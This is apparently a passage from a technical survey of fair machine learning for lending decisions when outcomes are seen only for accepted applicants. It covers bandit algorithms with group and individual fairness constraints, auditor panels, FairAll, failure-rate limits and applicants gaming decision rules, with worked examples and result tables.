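The bandit algorithm calls this fair solver repeatedly to choose probabilities for the candidate rules. It favours candidates with few estimated errors, but gives every candidate enough weight to keep its estimated error rate reliable, with greater precision for those that have done well. To give each decision a minimum probability, the algorithm mixes in the rules "accept everyone" and "reject everyone". Both have a gap of zero, so this exploration does not make the decisions less fair.

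The first phase has no gap, and later rounds use only candidates, constant rules and mixtures of these. With high probability, the first phase estimates every candidate's gap accurately, so all of these decisions stay within the looser limit, as the fairness guarantee requires. Regret is at most T₀ from the first phase plus order √T from the second, up to logarithmic factors.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time but may still be impractical. The proof sets the fair solver's tolerance to 1/T, and the bound on the number of ordinary solver calls grows with the inverse square of the tolerance. Ignoring constants, a single fair solution for a million applicants could take a trillion calls. Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues left the algorithm out of their experiments in *Don't Throw It Away!* (2022) because Bechavod and colleagues had provided neither experimental results nor an implementation.

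### Fewer errors or less slack

A longer first phase gives more precise estimates of the gaps but causes more errors. For any α from 1/4 to 1/2, the lender can have regret of order T^(2α) with slack of order T^(−α). The following figures are for a million applicants and ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

| α | Regret, T^(2α) | Slack, T^(−α) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1,000 | 0.032 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
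| 1/2 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |

Estimating a rate to within ε takes about 1/ε² outcomes, so halving the slack makes the first phase four times as long. At α = 1/2, this phase lasts all T rounds. Lowering α below 1/4 would not help, because the second phase has regret of order √T anyway. If the lender tolerates slack of order T^(−1/4), its regret grows no faster than without a fairness constraint, which is why Bechavod and colleagues call the effect of the constraint on regret mild.

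With 1,000 rules and δ = 0.001, the logarithm raises the slack for α = 1/4 from 0.032 to about 0.12 and lengthens the first phase from 1,000 applicants to about 3,700. If γ is 0.05, the lender is then allowed a gap of up to 0.17 between the groups' false positive rates, such as 20 percent in one group and 37 percent in the other.

### Why no algorithm has a better trade-off

Bechavod and colleagues prove that the trade-off is the best possible, up to constants and logarithmic factors. They construct two populations so similar that a lender cannot quickly tell them apart. The lender has four rules available, and γ now denotes the largest gap allowed.

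| Rule | Population 1: error rate, gap | Population 2: error rate, gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Reject everyone | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Rule h₁ | 0.25, 4γ | 0.25 − 2γ, 0 |
| Rule h₂ | 0.25 − 2γ, 0 | 0.25, 4γ |

In population 1, a mixture that uses h₁ with probability w has a gap of 4γw, so w can be at most 1/4. In population 2, h₂ has the same limit. Until the lender knows which population it faces, it must keep to both limits, so it has to use one of the constant rules about half the time. Each time it does, it makes at least 0.25 more errors on average than the best fair rule.

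Telling the populations apart takes on the order of 1/γ² rounds, so regret is at least of order 1/γ². Setting γ = T^(−α) makes this lower bound of order T^(2α).

The proof does not rely on labels being missing, so the bound applies even to a lender that sees every outcome. The loss comes from having to guarantee fairness before knowing which rules are fair. But the theorem's constants are so small that it gives little information about the actual number of errors. For a limit of 0.01, the proof covers less than one round.

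### Whether a lender could meet the conditions

The analysis assumes that people who would default make up a fixed share of applicants in each group, however large T is. In practice, a small share makes the gap between groups hard to estimate. Suppose that 10 percent of applicants belong to a minority and 10 percent of each group would default. If the lender accepts 1,000 people, it sees only about 10 defaulters from the minority. If a rule accepts 20 percent of defaulters in each group, the estimated gap between the groups' rates has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and the lender would have to accept about 17,800 applicants to reduce it to 3.2 points.

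Equal false negative rates would be much easier to check in this pool because most applicants repay. The same 1,000 loans include about 90 good borrowers from the minority and 810 from the majority. For a rule that rejects 10 percent of good borrowers in each group, the estimated gap in false negative rates has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points.

Accepting everyone can also be very expensive. If a repaid loan earns 10, a default loses 90, and 30 percent of applicants would default, a lender that accepts 1,000 applicants loses 20,000. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, object that a bank would be unlikely to adopt a strategy that brings huge losses in some years. Delay makes this worse, because until the outcomes of the first phase arrive, the only rules the lender can be sure are fair are accepting everyone and rejecting everyone.

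The guarantee also depends on a stable population. Suppose a rule accepts homeowners, and 20 percent of the people who would default in each group own a home. If house prices fall and this share rises to 40 percent in group A but not in group B, the same rule has a gap of 20 points between the groups. The algorithm would not adjust, because it never revises its list of candidates after the first phase.

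No algorithm can solve this problem for every possible sequence of applicants. Bechavod and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Blum and colleagues showing that even a learner that sees every label may be unable to equalise false positive and false negative rates across groups, on average over the whole history, when an adversary picks the applicants. This can happen even if each available rule equalises them on its own. The learner can still equalise overall error rates, which count both kinds of error together.

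Finally, the rules in H can use group membership, and the proof requires H to contain two rules that use only group membership, such as "accept every woman and no men". The proof mixes in a small amount of one of these rules to correct a remaining gap. The algorithm therefore doesn't directly apply to a lender that must ignore group membership.

### Putting a price on unequal acceptance

Kilbertus and colleagues let the lender trade equal treatment against profit instead of imposing a limit. They had shown that retraining a hard cutoff on accepted applicants can make wrong rejections permanent. Their alternative gives every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance and chooses those chances to maximise

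expected profit per applicant − (λ/2)(a₁ − a₂)²,

where a₁ and a₂ are the acceptance rates of the two groups. Profit is on the scale where a repaid loan earns 1 − c and a default loses c. With λ = 1 and acceptance rates of 50 and 30 percent, the penalty is 0.02 per applicant. If the rates are 50 and 40 percent, it falls to 0.005.

Because the penalty grows with the square of the gap, it is very small for small gaps. Suppose that narrowing the gap by one percentage point always reduces profit by 0.0005 per applicant. The lender then does best with a gap of 0.05/λ, which is 5 percentage points for λ = 1 and half a point for λ = 10. A finite penalty therefore usually leaves some inequality, and the lender cannot predict its size from λ without knowing how profit depends on the gap.

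The lender uses a *logistic policy*, which accepts an applicant with score s with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A *semi-logistic policy* accepts everyone whose score is at least zero and uses the same formula for the rest. Under both policies, someone with a score of −2 has a 12 percent chance of a loan, and someone with −4 has a 1.8 percent chance. Kilbertus and colleagues introduced the semi-logistic policy because randomly refusing people the model predicts will repay seems wasteful for the bank and open to challenge by the applicant.

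The lender learns the scoring formula by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the coefficients slightly in the direction that improves the objective. Each accepted applicant contributes (y − c)/p to the estimated slope of profit, where p was their chance of acceptance. With c = 0.7 and p = 0.1, a repayment raises the acceptance probability of similar applicants with a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3, and a default lowers it with a weight of 0.7/0.1 = 7. The fairness penalty also lowers acceptance in the favoured group and raises it in the other, in proportion to the current gap.

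Kilbertus and colleagues prove that exploring policies like these can come arbitrarily close to the best possible value of the objective. A lender can accept everyone the best rule would accept, and everyone else with probability 1/n for a large n. But this doesn't show that gradient ascent will find such a policy, or how many bad loans the lender would make on the way. They also don't bound regret or the acceptance gap in any particular round.

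The experiments used two artificial populations and COMPAS, a dataset of people whom Broward County, Florida, screened in 2013 and 2014 for their risk of reoffending. In one of the artificial populations, the applicants worth accepting fall into two separate ranges of the score. Retraining produced a cutoff that fit only one range, while the exploring policies eventually found the best single cutoff.

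For COMPAS, acceptance meant release on parole, and the outcome was whether the person was arrested again within two years. The retrained cutoff did slightly better at first, but after about 100 of 200 updates, the exploring policies had made more total profit, even counting their losses from exploring. Without any fairness penalty, they also had smaller differences in acceptance rates between white people and others. A large enough penalty made acceptance rates equal but reduced profit. The researchers treated COMPAS as if it represented everyone, though they acknowledge that it probably suffers from selective labels itself.

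### Learning from applicants without labels

Rateike and colleagues show that policies trained with inverse-probability weighting can give the same person very different decisions, depending on random starting values or on when the person applies. Their method, FairAll, reduces this instability by also using the features and group of rejected applicants.

FairAll uses a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks. The first compresses an applicant's features into a short code, and the second reconstructs the features from that code. The second network also receives the applicant's group separately, so the code does not have to contain it. The policy then uses only the code to decide whether to accept the applicant.

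1. Before making any decisions, train the autoencoder on a large set of people without labels. A university could use everyone who finished high school, including those who never applied.
2. Decide on a batch of applicants with the current policy, and observe the outcomes of those accepted.
3. Update the autoencoder using the whole batch, then retrain the policy. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

An autoencoder that included the outcome y would have a missing value for every rejected applicant. Rateike and colleagues replace y with profit, which is zero for anyone rejected, so they can train the autoencoder on all applicants without weighting. They still need weighting to train a separate classifier that predicts what rejected applicants would have done.

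In the tests, each method started with labels for 10 to 18 percent of its first batch and then made 200 updates. The table compares FairAll with a weighted logistic policy based on the work of Kilbertus and colleagues. It shows average profit per 100 applicants and the average gap in acceptance rates over all updates. "Credit" is a dataset of borrowers, and "Medical" is a survey used to predict heavy use of health care. The groups are defined by gender in Credit and by race in Medical.

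| Method | COMPAS: profit, gap | Credit: profit, gap | Medical: profit, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairAll | 6.2, 10.4 points | 20.3, 8.2 points | 8.0, 10.1 points |
| FairAll without step 1 | 5.1, 10.6 | 19.8, 7.8 | 7.7, 9.4 |
| Logistic policy with fairness penalty | 3.6, 10.8 | 19.4, 10.2 | 6.8, 11.0 |
| Logistic policy without penalty | 4.6, 14.6 | 20.4, 10.8 | 7.6, 19.1 |

FairAll clearly earned more than the penalised policy on COMPAS and the medical data. The evidence that it was fairer is weaker. Its gap was smaller on all three datasets, but by only 0.4 to 2 points, while results from different starting values had standard deviations of about 1 to 1.6 points. Its gap also varied less over time. On COMPAS, the standard deviation over the last 75 updates was 1.0 point, compared with 1.8 for the penalised policy.

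Rateike and colleagues' argument that FairAll is fair assumes that potential has the same distribution in every group, and that the recorded outcome, such as university grades, is a biased measure of it. Under these assumptions, a policy based on true potential accepts the same share of each group. In an artificial population where they could observe potential, FairAll seemed to sacrifice performance when they scored it on grades, but did about as well as an unconstrained policy when they scored it on potential.

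For a lender, the recorded outcome is repayment, and a default hurts both lender and borrower, whatever caused it. If discrimination in the job market lowers a group's income, its members may default more often through no fault of their own, and assuming equal potential does not make their loans affordable. Rateike and colleagues repeat a warning that a loan someone cannot repay can worsen inequality. They give no bound on their method's regret or on the gap in any round, and they assume that the population stays the same.

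### Limiting failures in every batch

Keswani and colleagues limit the *false discovery rate*, the share of accepted people who fail. A lender can calculate this share for its past decisions, which it can't do for the false positive rate. For instance, a lender that earns 200 on each repaid loan and loses 500 on each default makes a profit on every batch in which at most 15 percent of borrowers default.

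Their method divides applicants into familiar types, for which the lender has enough outcomes, and unfamiliar ones. Each batch runs as follows.

1. Train a rule on the familiar types, with a stricter limit on the failure rate than the overall one.
2. Apply this rule to the familiar applicants in the batch.
3. Accept a small number of unfamiliar applicants at random.
4. Observe the outcomes, and reclassify types as familiar once the lender has explored them enough.

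Suppose the overall limit is 15 percent, the limit for familiar applicants is 7.5 percent, and the lender accepts 1,000 familiar applicants. It can then accept 1,000 × (0.15 − 0.075)/(1 − 0.15) = 88 unfamiliar ones. Even if all 88 of them and 75 of the familiar borrowers default, 163 of the 1,088 loans fail, which is 15 percent.

The lender can make exploration fairer by choosing more of the unfamiliar applicants from groups it has seldom accepted. It can also require similar acceptance rates across groups among familiar applicants, but this is not enough on its own because familiar applicants may not represent everyone.

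Keswani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each batch stays within the limit if the original rule did and the batches are large enough. The required size grows with the number of applicant types. For ten yes-or-no features, two groups, a tolerance of 5 points and otherwise reasonable settings, their formula requires about 400 billion applicants per batch. They note that grouping similar types together could reduce the required size. The experiments used far smaller batches, so they show how the method behaves at sizes the proof doesn't cover.

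Another theorem, presented as a fairness result, shows that among familiar applicants, each new rule serves every group at least about as well as any earlier rule did. This limits how much worse a group can be served, but it does not make groups equal. The theorem would still hold if the lender's utility rose from 10 to 11 for one group and from 20 to 30 for another. The theory does not limit the difference between groups across all applicants, whereas Bechavod and colleagues guarantee such a limit.

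The main experiment used census data on about 251,000 Californians, 93 percent of them white and 7 percent Black. An income above $50,000 stood in for repaying a loan. The learner made decisions in 40 batches, earning $200 on each success and losing $500 on each failure. The table shows averages over all batches.

| Method | Revenue per batch | Share of accepted who fail | Gap in false negative rates |
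|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration with both fairness measures | $74,100 | 15% | 6 points |
| Exploration with neither | $71,500 | 15% | 8 points |
| Fairness constraint without exploration | $71,100 | 14% | 11 points |
| Method of Kilbertus and colleagues | $44,900 | 12% | 9 points |
| FairAll | −$17,200 | 12% | 2 points |

The method earned far more than the two older ones, but its advantage over the learner that did not explore is uncertain. The difference is $3,000 per batch, and the reported standard error for the exploring method is about $12,000. On German Credit, which has only 1,000 records, the two earned nearly the same, $8,800 and $8,700. Each German Credit batch was a random draw of 500 from the same records, with repeats, so the same applicants kept reappearing and a learner had less to gain from exploring. In both experiments, exploration was set to fall gradually to zero by the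 32nd batch.

FairAll's result looks contradictory, because a lender with these payoffs loses money only if more than 28.6 percent of its borrowers fail to repay. Keswani and colleagues explain that FairAll made many bad acceptances in the early batches. An average failure rate across batches can hide this, since a few large early batches can lose more than many small later ones earn. FairAll's result also shows that the gap between groups can be small even when the decisions would ruin the lender.

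The ranking of the older methods is not settled either. Rateike and colleagues found that FairAll earned more than a logistic policy with a fairness penalty on all three of their real datasets, but in this test it earned much less than Kilbertus and colleagues' method. The studies differ in their starting data and in how much a failure loses. In Rateike and colleagues' tests on COMPAS and the credit data, a failure lost only as much as a success earned, so early mistakes did less damage.

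## Consistent treatment of similar individuals

Equal acceptance and error rates across groups do not guarantee consistent treatment within a group. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants. In each group, 50 would repay, and those 50 have nearly identical files. The lender accepts the 25 of them who live north of a certain street, along with 5 of the 50 who would default. Both groups then have an acceptance rate of 30 percent, a false negative rate of 50 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent. But among applicants who would repay, only those north of the street get loans, even when neighbours across the street have the same income and debts.

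*Individual fairness*, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2012, requires similar people to have similar chances of acceptance. Let π(x) be the chance of acceptance for an applicant with features x, and let d(x, x′) be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how different two applicants are for the purpose of the decision. A policy is fair to a pair of applicants if

π(x) − π(x′) ≤ d(x, x′) + α,

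whichever of the two comes first. Here α is a small tolerance. If d is 0.1 for the two neighbours and α is 0.1, their chances may differ by at most 0.2. Under the lender's policy they differ by 1. Giving every good applicant in both groups an even chance would treat the neighbours alike and, on average, leave the group rates unchanged.

A hard cutoff breaks the limit whenever some applicants score just above the cutoff and others just below. If d is the difference between two credit scores, divided by 100, and α is 0.1, the chance of acceptance can rise from 0 to 1 only over a range of at least 90 points.

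### Auditors in place of a formula

Someone has to specify d, which is hard because it means deciding in general, for example, how many years of steady work make up for a missed payment. Gillen and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a human auditor could point to unfair pairs without writing down a formula for d. Their method assumed that the auditor's judgements followed a particular mathematical form and that she reported every violation. In 2020, Bechavod, Jung and Wu dropped both assumptions. Their auditor need not be consistent across pairs, so she may judge A close to B and B close to C but A far from C.

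Both methods use a single auditor at a time and assume the lender sees every label. Bechavod and Roth replace the auditor with a panel whose members may disagree, and assume the lender sees labels only for the people it accepts. Each round runs as follows.

1. The lender chooses a policy π, which is a mixture of rules from H.
2. A batch of k applicants arrives, and a panel of m auditors takes up its work.
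3. The lender draws one rule from π and applies it to the whole batch.
4. The panel examines the applicants' files and their chances of acceptance under π. It reports one pair whom the policy treats too differently, or reports that there is none.
5. The lender sees the labels of the people it accepted, and updates its policy.

The guarantees hold even if an adversary chooses the applicants, their labels and the panels of auditors. So, unlike Bechavod and colleagues' guarantees for groups, they don't require a stable population. The auditors don't need to know who would have repaid, so they can check how the lender treats rejected applicants.

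A pair counts as a violation if at least a share γ of the panel objects to it. Suppose five auditors put the difference between two applicants at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and three must object. With α at 0.1, the third-strictest auditor objects when the gap in the applicants' chances exceeds 0.3, and the two stricter ones then object as well. The panel's verdict on this pair therefore always matches the third-strictest auditor's, though a different auditor may be third-strictest for another pair. Bechavod and Roth use this equivalence to analyse a panel as if it were one auditor, even when its members contradict each other.

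### Turning objections into errors

The lender's aim is to keep both errors and violations low, so it adds them into one loss. If the panel reports that applicant a had too high a chance compared with applicant b, the loss for the round is

expected errors on the batch + C × [π(a) − π(b)],

where C sets how heavily unfairness counts. With C = 16 and chances of 0.8 and 0.4, the penalty is 6.4. If the panel reports nobody, there is no penalty.

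The lender does not know d, so it penalises the whole gap, including the part that the auditors would have tolerated. This works because of the benchmark. Bechavod and Roth compare the lender with the most accurate policy that would have had no violations in any round, even with a slightly smaller tolerance of α − ε. On a reported pair, the lender's gap is above d + α and the benchmark's gap is at most d + α − ε. Each violation therefore adds at least Cε to the lender's loss compared with the benchmark's, and

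Cε × (rounds with a violation) + regret in errors ≤ regret in combined loss.

To convert the penalty into ordinary classification errors, the lender next adds C copies of a to the batch with label 0 and C copies of b with label 1. In the example, the expected number of errors on the copies is 16 × 0.8 + 16 × 0.6 = 22.4, which is the penalty of 6.4 plus a constant 16. The labels on the copies are chosen to lower a's chance and raise b's, regardless of whether either would repay.

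The result is a *contextual combinatorial semi-bandit*, in which the learner picks several items in each round and sees the loss of each one, rather than only their total as in an ordinary bandit problem. Every case in the enlarged batch has two items, "accept" and "reject", and a rule picks one for each case. The losses are the altered ones that Bechavod and colleagues used for single applicants. Every rejection has a loss of ½, so the lender knows the loss of every item it picks. With k = 10 and C = 16, the batch grows from 10 cases to 42, with 84 items.

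### The bounds

Any semi-bandit algorithm can now do the learning. Bechavod and Roth first use Exp2, which, like EXP4.AT, keeps a weight on each of the N rules in H. Its regret in combined loss is at most of order (2k + 4C)^(3/2) √(T ln N).

This bound grows with C, so heavy penalties for unfairness weaken the guarantee on errors. But if C is too small, violations become worthwhile, because an unfair lender can make up to kT fewer errors over all rounds than the best fair policy, and this advantage can outweigh many penalties. The bound on violations therefore includes a term kT/(Cε), which falls as C rises. Setting C = T^(1/5) makes both bounds grow like T^(4/5). For a million rounds, C is about 16.

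The running time and memory of Exp2 grow in proportion to N, so the second version calls a solver instead, as Bechavod and colleagues' algorithm for groups does. It adds randomly generated examples to the past data and uses the solver to find the best rule on the mixture, so each call returns a random rule. It also needs a *separating set*, a list of s possible applicants chosen so that any two rules in H disagree about at least one of them. Suppose each rule in H selects some of 30 requirements and accepts anyone who meets all the selected ones. H then contains over a billion rules, but s is only 30, because the separating set can consist of 30 people who each fail a different requirement and meet the rest.

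The auditors need each applicant's chance of acceptance, but one call to the solver gives the lender only a single rule. Bechavod and Roth therefore call the solver T times in every round and use the share of the resulting rules that accept an applicant as an estimate of that chance. The table gives the bounds for both versions, omitting constants and, for the solver version, further logarithmic factors.

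| | Exp2 | Solver version |
|---|---|---|
| Weight C | T^(1/5) | T^(4/45) |
| Regret in errors | k^(3/2) T^(4/5) √ln N | k^(11/4) s^(3/4) T^(41/45) √ln N |
| Rounds with a violation | (1/ε) k^(3/2) T^(4/5) √ln N | (1/ε) k^(11/4) s^(3/4) T^(41/45) √ln N |
| Power of T when T is a million | 63,000 | 293,000 |

The bounds for Exp2 hold on average, and those for the solver version hold with high probability. The preprint's theorem for Exp2 has k^(3/5) in the bound on violations, but its proof gives k^(3/2).

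Without a fairness requirement, regret over T rounds would grow only like √T, which is 1,000 for a million rounds. Nobody has shown that fairness requires the extra errors. A lender that accepts everyone never commits a violation, but its regret can grow in proportion to T. It is an open question how many violations a lender must risk for its regret to grow more slowly than that.

### Other ways to count objections

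*Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) allows panels to combine their objections in many more ways. It requires only that the verdict on a pair depend on the objections to that pair alone, and that an additional objection never cancel a violation. For example, a panel of five auditors could report a pair if its senior auditor objects or if at least four auditors do. It could not report a pair when exactly one auditor objects but not when two do, because the second objection would clear the lender.

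Under any permitted scheme, except those that always or never result in an objection, the verdict on a given pair matches that of one auditor. Suppose the senior auditor in the earlier panel put the difference at 0.5. She is the most lenient, so the fourth-strictest auditor decides, and a gap above 0.4 is a violation. If the senior auditor is instead the strictest, she decides, and the limit is 0.15.

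The word "monotone" refers to this way of counting objections. Neither it nor individual fairness requires that better applicants have better chances. Since d is the same in both directions, a large difference between two applicants permits a large gap in their chances of acceptance, whichever of them is favored. If the auditors put the difference between an excellent applicant and a poor one at 0.9, a policy can give the excellent one a 10 percent chance and the poor one an 80 percent chance without a violation. Only the errors counted in the combined loss discourage such a policy. Joseph and colleagues studied a stricter requirement, that the chance of acceptance must rise with the true label. Bechavod and Roth object that true labels are generally unknowable, so the positive results for that requirement depend on strong assumptions.

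The 2024 paper also has better bounds for the solver version. Its algorithm multiplies the penalty by a weight instead of adding copies of applicants, so the batch stays the same size. With one-sided feedback and high probability, regret is at most of order

s^(3/4) k^(11/4) T^(5/6) √ln N,

and the number of rounds with a violation is at most of order

(1/ε) s^(3/4) k^(7/4) T^(5/6) √ln N.

When T is a million rounds, the factor that depends on T falls from 293,000 to 100,000. When the lender sees every label, the paper's bounds grow like T^(3/4), or about 32,000. Bechavod's March 2024 preprint gave a smaller regret bound for one-sided feedback, of order T^(2/3), with violations of order T^(5/6). The published version gives T^(5/6) for both.

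The new algorithm makes fewer solver calls because it estimates the applicants' chances only as precisely as the audit requires. With k = 10, ε = 0.1, a 5 percent risk of failure and T = 1,000,000 rounds, it draws about 127,000 rules per round to prepare the audit. Learning from the labels takes on the order of k²T^(1/3) more calls, which is 10,000 before constants. The earlier method used a million calls per round. The reduction grows with T, but 127,000 training runs for every ten applicants is still far too many for a lender.

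The guarantees are also of little use for realistic numbers of applicants. A bound on violations is informative only if it is below T, since otherwise it allows a violation in every round. With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, s and the logarithm, the bound falls below T only after about 3 trillion rounds for Exp2, 3 × 10¹⁶ for the 2024 algorithm and 10⁴² for the earlier solver version. The algorithms could perform much better in practice, but neither paper includes an experiment.

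### What a panel would have to do

Bechavod and Roth imagine a government-backed lender with a panel of ethicists and financial experts who know the history of redlining, the practice of refusing loans in certain neighbourhoods, often those with many Black residents. They recommend changing the panel's members regularly, so that the same few people do not hold power for long and nobody has to review too many decisions. Requiring several auditors to object reduces the influence of one person's bias, but does not help with a bias that most of them share. For example, if the whole panel sees applicants from two neighbourhoods as very different, it will not object when the lender treats them differently.

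A single auditor with a veto can make the benchmark so weak that a lender could match it and still make very poor decisions. Suppose one auditor considers all applicants equal, and the benchmark's tolerance α − ε is 0.1. The benchmark policy must then give any two people in a batch chances of acceptance within 0.1 of each other. If half of every batch would repay, the best such policy accepts those applicants 55 percent of the time and the others 45 percent of the time, so it is wrong about 45 percent of applicants.

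The panel's workload grows with the size of the batch, since ten applicants form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950. One reported pair per round is enough for the algorithm, but the auditors may have to find many more to agree on one. Suppose a pair counts as a violation only if at least two of three auditors object to it. All three object to pair P, and each also objects to a different second pair, Q, R or S. If each reports only one pair, they might name Q, R and S, and the panel would miss P. Bechavod and Roth acknowledge that auditors may have to list every pair they find unfair. According to Bechavod, only an auditor who can veto a decision alone can safely stop after finding one.

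The 2024 algorithm also assumes that the auditors can judge precisely. They see estimated chances, so they must use a tolerance of α − ε/2 to keep estimation errors from hiding a real violation. If α is 0.2 and ε is 0.1, they must object when a gap exceeds their own d by 0.15. People who cannot state d as a formula may find it hard to apply such an exact threshold.

Finally, the guarantee counts a round with one unfair pair the same as a round with a thousand. It also compares people only within a batch, so two applicants with identical files can have very different chances if they apply a week apart, for example because the lender has become stricter with experience. Bechavod notes Gupta and Kamble's result that regret would unavoidably grow in proportion to T if the limits also applied between rounds.

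### Equal chances and different outcomes

Individual fairness limits differences in people's chances of acceptance, so it allows two equally qualified people to get opposite decisions. Bechavod and Roth give an extreme example with two very similar applicants, where d is 0.1 and α is 0.2. One rule accepts only the first applicant, and another accepts only the second. Each rule on its own is a clear violation. A policy that chooses between them with a fair coin has no violation, because each applicant has a 50 percent chance of acceptance, even though every draw gives a loan to only one of them.

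Suppose two similar applicants each have a 50% chance of acceptance. A policy could toss a coin to choose which one to accept, toss a coin to accept both or reject both, or toss a separate coin for each. The applicants would always get different outcomes under the first policy, always the same outcome under the second, and different outcomes half the time under the third. The definition treats all three policies as equally fair because it considers each person's chance separately. Auditors who saw the decisions instead of the chances would always object to the first policy and never to the second.

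A lender cannot avoid the problem by always giving similar people the same decision. Suppose 300 applicants have credit scores from 501 to 800, one at each score. If any two applicants one point apart must get the same decision, then all 300 must. To accept some and reject others, the lender has to give different decisions to at least one pair of applicants who are one point apart. With a cutoff at 650, the applicant with 649 is always rejected. If the chance of acceptance instead rises gradually with the score, that applicant has nearly the same chance as the one with 650, but a rejected applicant may learn that someone with a lower score got a loan because of a random draw.

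## When applicants adapt to the decision rule

An applicant with a credit score of 649 who knows that the lender requires 650 has a reason to raise the score by a point. The learning methods described so far treat an applicant's features as fixed before the lender decides. If applicants respond to the rule, the lender's choice of rule affects both which outcomes it sees and what applicants report.

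Harris, Podimata and Wu (2023), in *Strategic Apple Tasting*, mention job seekers who add keywords to a CV in white type, which screening software reads but people don't see. They point out that missing labels and adaptation can make each other worse. The lender learns only from acceptances, and applicants alter their features to get accepted.

Applicants can adapt without deception. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, separates features that cause the outcome from those that only predict it. Paying off a debt raises a credit score and makes the borrower more likely to repay. Opening another credit card may raise the score without changing the chance of repayment. Researchers call this *gaming*. A lender should want to encourage the first and neutralise the second, but cannot tell from a higher score alone which one happened.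 Harris and colleagues assume that all adaptation is gaming.

### A cutoff that applicants can reach

Suppose applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a loan to someone with a true score of x earns x − 60 dollars on average. The lender should accept applicants with true scores of 60 and above. Every applicant can raise their reported score by up to 10 points, but will do so only if it gets them a loan, and only by as much as they need.

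If the lender announces a cutoff of 60, applicants with true scores from 50 to 60 report 60, and loans to them lose $5 on average. If it announces 70 instead, applicants with true scores between 60 and 70 report 70, and nobody below 60 can reach the cutoff. The lender then accepts the same people as it would with a cutoff of 60 and honest reports.

The higher cutoff corrects the decisions but not the data.

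| Report, with a cutoff of 70 | Is the report true? | Does the lender see the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | yes | no |
| Exactly 70 | usually not | yes |
| Above 70 | yes | yes |

People who report 70 have an average true score of 65, so loans to them earn $5 on average instead of the $10 they would earn if their true scores were 70. A lender that fits a straight line to all its loans would put the break-even score at 63.75 and raise the cutoff to 73.75. If it keeps refitting to each new batch, its estimate settles at about 64.9. It then permanently rejects everyone with true scores between 60 and 64.9, or about one in eight of the applicants it should accept.

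If the lender drops the reports at exactly 70, the line through the remaining outcomes gives the correct break-even score of 60. But those outcomes all come from people above 70, so this works only if the relationship stays linear below 70.

### Learning from reports above the cutoff

Harris and colleagues extend this idea to d features. The expected profit from a loan is a linear function of the applicant's true features, with unknown coefficients θ. An applicant can move their features by a distance of at most δ, and makes the smallest change that gets them accepted. The lender knows δ and announces its rule before each applicant arrives.

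1. Accept the first d applicants. They get loans whatever they report, so they have no reason to alter anything.
2. Estimate θ by least squares from the trusted data.
3. Accept the next applicant if the profit predicted from their reported features is at least r₀ + δ‖θ̂‖. Here r₀ is the payoff from a rejection, and ‖θ̂‖ is the length of the estimated coefficient vector. The term δ‖θ̂‖ is the most that gaming can add to a prediction.
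4. If the predicted profit is strictly above this cutoff, add the applicant's features and outcome to the trusted data. Return to step 2.

Harris and colleagues measure *strategic regret*, which is the profit the best rule would have earned if everyone had reported honestly, minus the lender's actual profit. A weaker measure, *Stackelberg regret*, compares the lender's profit with what the best fixed rule would have earned if applicants had responded to that rule too.

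The two benchmarks are the same in the example because a cutoff of 70 fully offsets the gaming. They differ if only half the applicants can add 10 points and the rest can't add any. The best cutoff is then 65, which admits gamers with true scores from 55 to 60 and excludes honest applicants with scores from 60 to 65. These errors cost an average of 12.5 cents per applicant. A lender that always used this cutoff would have no Stackelberg regret compared with other cutoffs, but its strategic regret would be $1,250 over 10,000 applicants.

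Even when everyone can game equally well, the raised cutoff hurts honest applicants. Someone with a true score of 65 deserves a loan but has to exaggerate to get one.

### How regret depends on the number of features

When applicants come at random from a fixed population, the algorithm's strategic regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors. After the first d loans, the algorithm is greedy and never explores. Exploration is unnecessary because the theorem assumes that applicants' features cover the surface of a sphere of radius 1, with at least a minimum density everywhere, so some applicants score above the raised cutoff whatever direction the estimated coefficients point in.

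The one-feature example lacks this protection. If a lender first estimated the break-even score at 92, it would set its cutoff at 102. Applicants with true scores from 92 to 100 would get loans by reporting exactly 102, and nobody would report more. The lender would therefore gain no trusted data and never correct its estimate. Without gaming, the same applicants would have reported their true scores, and the lender could have used their outcomes to correct its estimate.

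More features make trustworthy data scarcer. If applicants are evenly distributed over the sphere and δ is 0.5, the share who clear the cutoff is 25 percent with three features, 5.9 percent with ten and 0.2 percent with thirty. Harris and colleagues prove that no sequence of linear rules can raise this share on average. Their regret bound reflects the scarcity. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, it is

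d^(5/2) (1 − δ)^(−d/2) √T.

They also analyse a version of explore-then-commit, which has regret of order d T^(2/3). With ten features and δ = 0.5, the √T bound drops below this only after about 10¹⁸ applicants, ignoring constants. A third algorithm starts with explore-then-commit and switches to the greedy method if the horizon is long enough, so its bound is of the same order as the smaller of the two.

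When an adversary picks the applicants, Harris and colleagues give a different algorithm with regret of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)), up to logarithmic factors. For a million applicants, that is 10,000 with one feature, about 31,600 with two and about 316,000 with ten. The algorithm keeps a weight on each rule in a grid, but after each decision it can update only the rule it used. EXP4.AT could update every rule because it knew the applicant's features. Here, an applicant who reports 70 may have a true value anywhere from 60 to 70, so the lender cannot tell whether a cutoff of 75 would have excluded that person. The grid also grows exponentially with the number of features, which makes the method impractical when there are many.

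Gaming does much less damage when the learner sees every outcome. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, study a setting with N rules, T applicants and a learner that knows which alterations are possible. They achieve Stackelberg regret of order √(T ln N), the same rate as without gaming. Their learner sometimes announces that it will accept everyone, which removes any reason to alter features. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 applicants, it does this in about 2.6 percent of rounds. Applicants alter their features only when doing so gets them accepted, so a rejected applicant's reported features must be true, and the learner can learn from them too. A lender with one-sided feedback would see those true features but not the outcome.

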